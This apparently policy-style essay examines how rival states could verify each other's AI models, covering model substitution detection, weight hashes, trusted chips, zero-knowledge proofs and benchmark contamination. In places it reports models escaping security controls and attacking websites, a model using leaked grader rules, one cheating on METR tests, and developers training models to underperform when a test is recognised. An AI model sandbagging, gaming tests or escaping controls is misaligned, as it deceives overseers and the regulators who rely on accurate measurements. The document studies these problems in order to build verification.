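Accidents can also reveal an internal model. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models escaped security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. An attack on a real system is better evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark score, and the victim can detect it without the developer's help. But without the companies' admissions, it would have been hard to tell whether the attacks came from an unreleased model or from skilled people using a public one. Such accidents may also become rarer, since OpenAI cut its models off from the internet before it resumed training.

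Employees know much more. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple, familiar and almost ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 500 people know, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 92% (1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>). If 30 know, it is 14%. Word of a commercial model used across a whole company is therefore likely to get out, while a small military project might stay secret. American mathematicians and OpenAI learned of each other's work through rumour in August and September, but the rumours did not give anyone a model to test.

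Interviews with A's engineers, if A allowed them, could reveal inconsistencies, though the engineers might lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden models without A's permission. Baker and colleagues note that other parties would find the resulting evidence harder to verify. For example, B might learn from an intercepted message that A had broken the agreement, but be unable to prove it without revealing how it knew.

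### What developers tell their own governments

Governments have begun to require some reporting on internal models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models and send the state quarterly summaries. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. According to Kwon and Casper, the confidential summaries do not include the underlying test data, and the state has no independent way to verify them.

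New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar rules on internal use. The version that Kwon and Casper examined sets a 72-hour deadline for incidents and requires developers to register. New York would learn from registration which companies to ask, but not which internal models they have. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they could enforce it only when a company released a system.

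It is less clear whether the European Union's rules cover unreleased models. Under its code of practice, companies should describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. But Pistillo explains that the AI Act applies to general-purpose models once a company places them on the market, and exempts some research. He argues that a company could still come under the Act by building a model into a system that its own staff in Europe use. The Act also supports the opposite reading, since a recital exempts some purely internal processes.

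None of these rules gives a foreign government a right to the reports, so a Chinese analyst sees only what the company or the regulator chooses to publish. Kwon and Casper conclude that even a domestic regulator cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish more information about their models, including how far the internal ones differ from the public ones and how the internal ones score on a few benchmarks. Companies would update the scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came first, and would give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties. Charnock and colleagues concede that some disclosures could push competitors to speed up. A rival state would benefit from the published scores but would have to trust the company's own testing.

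In September 2026 Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked institute in Beijing, called for American companies to disclose first. The request is reasonable if American companies have the stronger hidden models, as the incentives suggest. But disclosure by American companies alone would let only Beijing work out the gap between the two countries' internal models. Suppose China's released models trail America's by eight months, and American companies hold models for three months before release and Chinese companies for one. If Beijing can find out its own companies' delay, it needs only the American figure to calculate an internal gap of ten months. Washington could get the American figure from its own companies, but would still lack the Chinese one.

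## Checking that the tested model is the one trained and used

B's test score for A's model is useful only if A's cyber service runs that same model and A has not trained it further since the test. A supplies the model for the test and also runs the service, so A could easily use a different model for each.

### How the tested model can differ

| Difference | Effect on B's hacking test | Possible innocent reason |
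|---|---|---|
| A weaker model in its place | Lower score | The weaker model costs less to run |
| An earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Usually a lower score | Training continued while B was testing |
| Compression | Slightly lower score, sometimes much lower | The model needs less memory |
| Training data left out | Lower score on the skill concerned | The developer does not want to help criminals |
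| Stricter safeguards | More refusals | The developer wants to prevent misuse |
| Fine-tuning after the test | None, because B has already recorded the score | Routine updates |

Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as secretly using a model other than the one the company advertises and bills for. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), the substitute is typically cheaper to run, such as an older or smaller model from the same family, or another developer's model. A dishonest seller swaps in a weaker model to save money, and A would do it to get a low score, so B can use the methods that customers use to catch sellers.

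Compression usually means quantization, which is storing each weight with fewer digits. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Few organisations can run the larger file, so many users will run a compressed copy.

### Llama 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Volkswagen

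In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd. An analyst who used the rating to judge the public weights would have overestimated them. People noticed the mismatch quickly because they could download one version and question the other.

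Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case because users can download only the version trained without security data. For that version, Moonshot AI removed the security data from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. In Moonshot's exploit test, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The downloadable version solved 81.0% of the test, and the version users can't download solved 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified either figure, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

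Moonshot may sell the weaker version of its model as well as give it away. ITHome's table of scores lists 81.0% as the result for K3.1 Pro. kv.by calls the 90.5% model the original, but The Indian Express describes it as a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, and Moonshot presents it as a checkpoint for comparison. If Moonshot does sell the weaker model, tests of the API and of the downloaded weights would agree, and both would miss the stronger model.

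Testers can also use a model before they can check which version it is. Customers could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 but could not download it until 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. NIST's published assessment of Kimi K3 has the same limitation, so its score applies to whichever version the testers used in July.

The Volkswagen scandal shows that a product can cheat a test without being swapped for another. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers at West Virginia University had found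 the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. A could likewise train its model to underperform when it recognises a test, so B's inspectors could confirm that they had the right weights and still underestimate the model's capabilities.

### A hash of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. Before the test, A calculates the hash of its weights *W* and gives B the result, *h*:

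*h* = SHA-256(*W*)

B cannot work out the weights from *h*, although it could recognise a public model by hashing that model and comparing the results. At the test site, B's inspectors hash the file that the computer is about to load and compare the result with *h*. A cannot prepare a strong and a weak model with the same hash, because finding two such files would take about 2<sup>128</sup> (3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) attempts, more than a trillion times the number of operations in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

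The commitment should also cover the software that runs the model, including any hidden instructions it adds to each prompt. Otherwise A could load the right weights but tell the model to answer badly. The inspectors must control the program that calculates the hash, since A's computer could display *h* while loading a different file.

A matching hash shows only that B tested the file A had committed to. A could have committed to a weak model from the start. The hash doesn't show how A trained the weights or which model its cyber service runs. A compressed copy or a slightly updated model also has a hash unrelated to the original's, so A would have to commit to each version separately, and B would have to decide which ones to test again.

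The commitment is still useful later. If B's intelligence service obtained a copy of the model that A's hackers use, B could hash it and show other states whether it was the model A had submitted.

### Comparing answers with reference weights

A customer who cannot inspect the computer running a model can compare the model's answers with those of a known copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to an API and to a copy of the model that the tester runs. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so even two sets of answers from the same model will differ. The test therefore checks whether answers differ more between the sets than within them.

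The most effective version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then combines three averages:

*D* = (similarity within the reference set) + (similarity within the API set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

Suppose each answer has 50 tokens, and two answers from the same set match at 6 positions on average. If answers from different sets also match at 6 positions, *D* is 6 + 6 − (2 × 6) = 0. If they match at only 4, *D* is 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. To find out how large *D* becomes by chance, Gao and colleagues compared the reference model with itself 1,000 times. They set the threshold at a level that an API serving the reference model would exceed 5% of the time.

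They used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia as prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each. The detection rates depended on what had changed:

| Change | Share of trials in which the test detected it |
|---|---|
| Compression or watermarking (hidden patterns that identify a text's source) | 77% (median) |
| Fine-tuning with one pass through 1,000 examples | Over 50% |
| Llama 3 8B in place of Llama 3.1 8B, or the reverse | 76% |
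| Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 3.1 70B, or the reverse | 75% |
| Other swaps among 13 models | 100% |

The test was much worse at detecting a model stored at 16 bits per weight instead of 32, but this change should also have little effect on the model's abilities. The result for the Llama family is more worrying for B, since A would probably substitute an earlier or smaller model of its own.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights, whereas false alarms alone would have produced one or two. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

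Fine-tuning on computer code changed a model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts by a detectable amount, so two versions of K3.1 Pro with different security training would probably also answer harmless prompts differently. Since November, anyone able to run the published weights could use this method to investigate whether Moonshot's API serves the same model. They would need to run the weights at the same precision as Moonshot, because compressing them to fit a smaller machine could itself cause a detectable difference.

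Honest services also change the settings that control how a model answers. *API-TAIL* lists the randomness of token choice (the "temperature"), penalties for repetition, default instructions and the software that runs the model, and notes that providers rarely document them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often such changes raise a false alarm:

| Change | Flagged as a substitution |
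|---|---|
| A different model | 78% |
| The same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| The same model, very different temperature | 30% |
| The same model, no randomness | 60% |
| The same model, reasoning effort changed between minimum and high | 61% |

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has substituted another model. If the only innocent explanation for an alarm is a small change in temperature, an alarm raises the probability to 52%, because it is almost ten times as likely under substitution as under the temperature change. If A may have changed the reasoning effort, the probability rises only to 12%, so the test could not settle whether A had switched models. B would still want to know about a lower effort setting, because it can also weaken a model's score.

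A can also mix the two models, so that only a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute. The average features of the API's answers then move only a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute's. *D* is the square of that distance, so it is multiplied by ρ<sup>2</sup>. At ρ = 1%, *D* is one ten-thousandth of its value under full substitution. Since chance variation in *D* falls roughly in proportion to the number of answers, B would need about 10,000 times as many answers, or 2.5 million from each side instead of 250.

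A would gain little from such a small share during B's test, because it would barely lower the score. A could distort the result more by recognising the comparison prompts and answering only those with the correct model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes dishonest providers evading benchmarks in a similar way. B could make this harder by running the comparison on the same hacking tasks that it uses for the capability test.

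A Chinese tester of a closed American model has no reference weights. It can compare the API's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which reveals changes but not whether the model was genuine originally. It can also compare an intermediary with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, using four benchmarks. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed from OpenAI's own on tests of mathematics and science. A service that passes may still be cheating, because the comparison covers only the sampled questions.

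Testing becomes harder still when the company hides the model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) considers users who see only a summary of that reasoning and cannot control how the service chooses its tokens or what it records. It warns that methods based only on a model's style or answers are often weak at detecting realistic model substitution. Between rival states, the developer would have to supply further evidence, such as evidence from the computer itself.

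### Chips that report what they run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that runs approved code on data the machine's operator is not meant to see. Its chip can produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which code and data it has loaded. MIRI gives Nvidia's Confidential Computing as an existing example. A test could work as follows:

1. A and B agree on the test program, and each keeps its hash.
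2. A loads its encrypted weights into the protected area, and B loads its questions.
3. The chip hashes the program and the weights and signs the results with a private key that the manufacturer placed in the chip.
4. B checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the weights' hash with the one A had committed to.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, designed for cases in which the developer and the auditor do not trust each other, that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. MIRI suggests also requiring the code and weights to match those A used in training or uses in deployment, which could expose an attempt to submit a weaker model. If A ran its public service on such chips, every answer could come with a signed hash, so B would no longer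 need to infer the model's identity from its answers.

The signature can be trusted only if the chip's private key stays secret. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated the protections of current chips. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and use it to report a false location. A could use the same key to sign a false statement that the chip had run the declared model. A's engineers would have the necessary physical access to any computer on A's territory.

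The two states would also have to trust the manufacturer. If the chips came from Nvidia, Beijing would depend on an American company to protect the chips' keys and keep backdoors out of their designs. Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese chip.

### Proofs that do not depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets A convince B that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A commits to its weights, runs the model on B's questions and then turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. Special software produces a short proof that the equations hold. B can check the proof quickly on its own computer. The statement that A proves has the form:

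There are weights *W* whose commitment is *h*, and running the agreed model with *W* on question *x* gives answer *y*.

B can mark the answers itself, or A can include the marking in the proof. A cannot cheat by tampering with a chip, because the proof relies on mathematics, not a manufacturer's key. But like the hash, the proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answers, and A may have committed to a model that its cyber service never uses.

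The main obstacle to proving which model produced a test's results is computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so if the time grew in proportion, proving one run would take about two hours. If each run covered 2,000 tokens, a hacking attempt of a million tokens would need 500 proofs, which would take 1,000 hours, and a test of 300 attempts would take one machine 34 years. More machines and faster software would shorten this, but a complete proof of a long test remains impractical for the largest models.

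### Re-running a random sample

A can also log its model's answers and let B check a sample. For each answer, A stores the prompt, the answer, the settings and the random numbers used to choose tokens. It sends B a hash of each record, so that it cannot change the record afterwards without B noticing. B then picks some records at random, and a computer that both sides trust reruns them with the committed weights. MIRI lists this kind of logging and rerunning among the ways to verify what a data centre has been doing.

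Suppose that a different model produced 1% of A's recorded answers and that a check always recognises a substituted answer. The chance that 299 random checks all miss the substitution is 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%, so B needs 299 checks to catch it with 95% probability. This number is almost the same whether A has recorded a hundred thousand answers or a billion. If the share were 0.1%, B would need 2,995 checks. If the share were 1% but a check recognised a substituted answer only half the time, B would need 598.

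False alarms matter as much as missed cases. Chips that perform the same additions in a different order can produce slightly different results, and a small difference can change a token and every token after it. The checking computer should therefore calculate how probable each token of the recorded answer was, given the recorded tokens before it, as *API-TAIL* does with returned texts. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of honest answers, 299 checks would produce about three false alarms, and B could not distinguish an honest A from one that had replaced 1% of its answers.

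Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. A could commit to the complete record of a capability test and then prove only 299 randomly chosen runs. If each proof took two hours, one machine would finish in about 25 days.

The same idea can connect the weights to the training run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights during training so that inspectors can later check the developer's account of the run. Suppose A divides a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into 10,000 segments and commits to the weights at the end of each. B chooses a segment, and the trusted computer repeats the training from the snapshot before it and compares the result with the snapshot after it. Repeating 299 segments would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or nearly three months on a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips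 running at 40% of their peak speed.

B should always check the last training segments and choose the others at random. A few examples at the end of training can teach a model to hide an ability, and if those examples fit into one segment, 299 random checks would have only a 3% chance of checking that segment. B should also look at the training data for the last segments, since A could honestly record a run meant to make the model fail.

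Sampling covers only the computers and runs that A records. B would need to know where A's chips are to find an unrecorded data centre. A's cyber service would also object to recording its operations, even if the trusted computer reported only whether each answer matched.

### What the checks require

| Check | Access B needs | What a pass establishes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The file, and control of the hashing program | B tested the file that A committed to | Ready |
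| Comparison of answers | An API and reference weights | The sampled answers are consistent with the reference model | Ready for open-weight models, weak for closed ones |
| TEE with remote attestation | The chip's signed statement | The chip ran the stated code and weights, if its key is safe | Prototypes, which a state could probably defeat on its own territory |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, the questions and the proof | The committed weights produced the answers | Too slow for complete tests of the largest models |
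| Re-running a sample | Complete records and a trusted computer | Nearly all the recorded work used the committed weights | Possible in principle, but states would have to build the system |

A and B could start with a hash of the model's weights and a supervised test, then compare the tested weights with A's public service every few months. That would expose a crude swap in the public product, but not what happens on an isolated computer in A's cyber service, where the operators could copy the approved weights and fine-tune them.

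Fine-tuning takes so little compute that A might need only a handful of unrecorded chips to improve a private copy of the model, and none of these checks would detect it. B can reduce this risk by fine-tuning the model before measuring it, which B should do anyway to recover hidden abilities. A's private copy would then be more capable than the model B measured only if A had trained it better than B did.

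## How testing a rival's model can give away the tests

To recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning, B needs correct answers to the kind of task the treaty covers. If the fine-tuning runs on A's computers, A can read those answers. Any test on A's computers carries a similar risk, and A may end up learning more about B's tests than B learns about A's model.

### What A could learn

The most obvious loss is the questions, because A can train its model on them. Let *p* be the share of flaws that the model can really exploit, λ the share of B's tasks that A has seen, and *r* the model's success rate on those tasks after training. B then measures

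*S* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*r*

A company that wants to impress customers would try to raise *r*, but under the treaty A would try to lower it. If the model can exploit 60% of the flaws, A can bring its score down to the 50% limit by seeing only a sixth of the tasks and training the model to fail those tasks every time (*r* = 0).

Some tests also contain dangerous material. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that B has found and not reported to the software's makers. Once A has seen such a flaw, it can use it to attack B or fix it on its own computers, and both make the flaw less valuable to B. In biology the danger is mostly in the answers, because a marking guide for a question about making a pathogen more harmful is itself a set of instructions. B can keep the marking guide private if it only asks the model questions, but not if it fine-tunes the model on A's service.

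B's prompts and scaffold reveal its methods. A could use those methods to get better results from its own model, or train the model to underperform when it recognises them. B's choice of topics also reveals some of its priorities. If a third of the tasks concern water plant controllers, A can infer that B either fears an attack on its own water supply or is interested in attacking another state's.

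### From a query to a training run

In an API test, encryption protects B's request only on its way to A's server, which has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The server usually logs the request and the reply, along with the account and the time. A's staff can search the logs for a burst of similar questions from one account. They can then write correct answers, or have a stronger model write them, and add the questions and answers to the training data for the next version.

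Long hacking tasks reveal the most about B's tests. The model rereads the record of its work at every step, so the last request of an attempt contains almost the whole attempt, including B's instructions and everything that B's simulated network sent back. A could reconstruct much of the network from the logs of a few attempts.

Questions can also leak by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* says this can happen when developers copy benchmark files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or use fine-tuning data that includes them. Some developers train on test questions on purpose.

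Outside testers have relied on contracts in which developers promise not to log their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires trust and that the questions could still end up in training data by accident. A customer can sue a company that breaks such a promise, but B would have little legal recourse against A.

If B can download the weights instead, A learns only what B publishes about the test. That can still help A a little. CAISI's description of its private PortBench tasks, for example, shows developers what kind of task to practise.

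The United States can therefore test most leading Chinese models without revealing its questions. Kimi K3 may have been an exception, because CAISI and UK AISI tested it before anyone could download it. CAISI can also protect its questions when it tests American models, since its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A Chinese tester who queries a closed American model reveals its questions to an American company.

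### How far leaked questions raise a score

Researchers have measured how much leaked questions raise scores by leaking them on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model from Alibaba. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples. The other was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the contents of six benchmarks repeated three times, for a total of 13,735 examples. The contaminated copy averaged 53% on the six benchmarks and the clean one 42%. On one mathematics contest, contamination raised the score from 22% to 40%.

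In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' answers to original questions with their answers to reworded versions. Models that had trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after a correction for the difficulty of the rewording.

Some recent commercial models show the same problem. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers from Xinxu AI and GAIR gave four Chinese base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced four more programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval, including the original's misspelling "examble".

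The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview-Base | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
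| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Base | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE went from first to last. The recalculated averages are probably too low, because a model could have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. They can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on questions it did not write out in this experiment.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 now looks less certain too. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November that the model sometimes treated rules from the benchmark's hidden marking tests as part of its instructions. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the original rule. Their report has not been peer reviewed, but researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR repeated the experiment. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's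 work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

The model might have guessed some of these rules. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which a musician might also know. But even if K3.1 Pro passed all nine tasks only because of leaked rules, that would explain only about 14 of the 54 points it gained. The rest could come from better skills or from leaked material that it used without mentioning.

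Contamination distorts a comparison between two models only if it affects them differently. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 older public models ranked almost the same on the original questions as on the reworded ones, and no model moved more than three places. B cannot count on such a stable ranking when it compares its own models with A's, because companies use different training data. Contamination varied enough among the four base models in the table to reverse their order, even though all four come from one country.

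### What a gap between public and held-out scores means

A model that has memorised a public test should do worse on a held-out test of the same skill. The gap can have other causes, however. Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, because rewording had made the questions harder. B can correct for this with a reference model that has not seen the public test:

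contamination ≈ (public<sub>A</sub> − held-out<sub>A</sub>) − (public<sub>ref</sub> − held-out<sub>ref</sub>)

If A's model scores 25 points lower on the held-out test than on the public one, and the reference model scores 21 points lower, most of A's drop comes from the held-out test being harder. The reference model must not have seen the public test, or subtracting its drop will hide part of A's contamination.

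The study of base models also makes one comparison without such a reference. On 89 programming tasks with small changes to their requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any model. A developer can also cause a gap without cheating, by practising on similar tasks or by tuning its scaffold to the public format.

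A model can also be contaminated without showing a gap. Xiao and Cheng's comparison missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, and only newly written questions revealed the contamination. Xiao and Cheng also cite evidence that later reinforcement learning can conceal contamination.

Under the treaty, the gap would be reversed, with a lower score on old tasks than on new ones. Suppose A's model exploits 45% of the flaws in tasks that B used last year and 60% in new tasks that B's own models find equally hard. The most likely explanation is that A trained its model to fail the old tasks. B should therefore include some old tasks in each test and compare the two scores.

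### Private, fresh and harmless questions

B could use each private test only once. In the trial that Trask and colleagues describe, the testers took their questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Such reserves take a long time to build. If an expert needs two days to write and check a hacking task, a test of 300 tasks takes one person nearly three years.

Single-use tests also make it hard to compare models over time. CAISI's rating scale depends on different models attempting the same tasks, and it assumes that the tasks work the same way for every model. A leaked task breaks that assumption. B could keep a permanent set of tasks for models it runs itself, and use up perhaps 30 out of 300 each time it tests a model through an API.

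Generating new questions for each test is cheaper. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents speed up scientific programs, times each program on inputs generated from secret random numbers. The agent learns only how much faster its program ran. The system flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions as suspicious. Generating questions works when a computer can produce endless variations of a task. Hacking tasks are harder to vary because a generated flaw tends to be simpler than a real one. If the task's author planted the flaw in existing code, a model may also remember the original program, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests.

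B can keep dangerous material out of the test by using harmless stand-in tasks that need similar skills. The 2024 benchmark WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), for example, tests knowledge related to weapons but leaves out the most sensitive details. But B must know how closely success on a stand-in tracks success on the real task. A stand-in that tested only general coding would probably have shown little difference between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the one with security training was better at hacking.

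### A sealed run from start to finish

None of these defences lets B use its best questions on a closed model and keep them secret. Until 2026, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side always had to risk showing its secret to the other. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes software for joint computing on private data. It had tried an alternative with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

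In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which Google did not see the questions and the testers did not see the weights. AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI, ran one with questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions about harmful content. Both used a TEE, the kind of protected computer that can sign a statement of what it is running. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, set out the procedure:

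1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the questions and the marking code.
2. One of them starts the TEE and pays for it. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the machine for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise on.
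5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with sensitive parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine.
7. Once both approve, the machine runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed on.

When the test is over, they shut the machine down, which destroys its encryption keys.

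The trial shows that the procedure works between organisations that already cooperate. Google could not rewrite all of its code with open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some that it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and checked the machine's signed statements. The protection depends on the owner of the computers not colluding with the maker of the chips, but here that owner was also the developer under test. Rival states would need to find a host that both accept.

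Sealed tests are also limited by scale. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that they needed significant efficiency gains before they would suit frontier systems. Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead of under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. But they ran a small model on a single chip, and they acknowledge that the largest models will need clusters of protected machines.

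The United States has begun its own research through an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, which NIST announced on 27 March 2026 in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers tests in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement describes aims, such as informing voluntary standards, and does not mention foreign models. CAISI does not appear to have published any results since, and it was not a partner in the August trial.

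### What the sealed machine should release

In the trial, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff marked them. Between A and B, this would leak information from the model's owner to the tester, because the answers to a hacking test may be working attacks. The marking would therefore have to happen inside the machine.

B's marking code could hide information about A's model even in a score. A score out of 300 has 301 possible values, so it can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 301, or about 8.2 bits. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, while a full record of the test could carry millions.

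Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Measuring a container's radiation could confirm that it holds a real warhead, but would also reveal the warhead's design. One solution is to check only a few agreed attributes. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a method to confirm that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade and that its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The alternative is to compare the item's radiation with a template, a measurement of a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

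Both methods use an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or a red light. The host fears that the device records more than it shows, and the inspector fears that the host rigged it to show green. A sealed AI test has the same weakness, since both states have to trust the same device.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. The host places the warhead between a neutron source and a set of detectors that form a bubble for some of the neutrons that reach them. Beforehand, the host secretly fills each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total to the same number, *N*, for a genuine warhead. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number that a genuine warhead would add at detector *i*, the host starts with *N* − *c*<sub>i</sub>, and the inspector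 reads

(*N* − *c*<sub>i</sub>) + *c*<sub>i</sub> = *N*

Suppose *N* is 5,000, and a genuine warhead would add 1,200 bubbles at one detector and 3,000 at another. The host starts the detectors at 3,800 and 2,000, so the inspector sees 5,000 at both, apart from random variation. If the host has removed some of the warhead's material, the totals no longer match *N*.

The host could still cheat by filling the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector asks for two sets of detectors and randomly chooses which to use on the template and which on the item under inspection. A host who prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught each round, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten rounds. The tests in the 2014 paper were only calculations, though some of the same researchers later used the method to compare arrangements of metal cubes.

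For A and B, an attribute test would show whether the model exploits more than half of the flaws, and a template test would show whether it does better than a reference model that both sides can run, such as an open-weight one. But the nuclear protocol protects only the host's secret, and B also has questions to hide. The closest equivalent is the zero-knowledge proof, which is still too slow for long tests of the largest models.

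With only a yes-or-no answer, B also could not tell whether a low score meant that the model had refused the tasks, run out of tokens, stopped trying or cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The marking program could also report how often the model refused or ran out of tokens, which would reveal a few more bits. A should accept that, because a bare "no" would leave B unconvinced.

### Can A trust a test it cannot see?

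A would object that B could fill a secret test with easy tasks, or mark it unfairly, and then accuse A of breaking the treaty. Beijing has little reason to accept the results of American tests when Americans themselves cannot read the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration did not publish the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework after a non-profit sued.

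B can keep its questions secret and still publish the rules. For the MLCommons questions, working groups that included AVERI staff wrote the categories of harm and the marking criteria, while the question suppliers worked under non-disclosure agreements. A and B could likewise agree on the class of flaws, the number of attempts and the definition of success.

B can also commit to its test before the run, as A does with its weights. B hashes each task together with its marking rule and a long random number, then gives A the list of hashes. The random number stops A from confirming a guess at a task by hashing it. After the run, A picks some tasks at random and B reveals them. If a tenth of the tasks were unfair, 29 revealed tasks would include at least one unfair task with 95% probability. B cannot reuse those 29 tasks in future tests. The hashes show that B did not change the test after seeing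 the result, but they do not prevent leaks.

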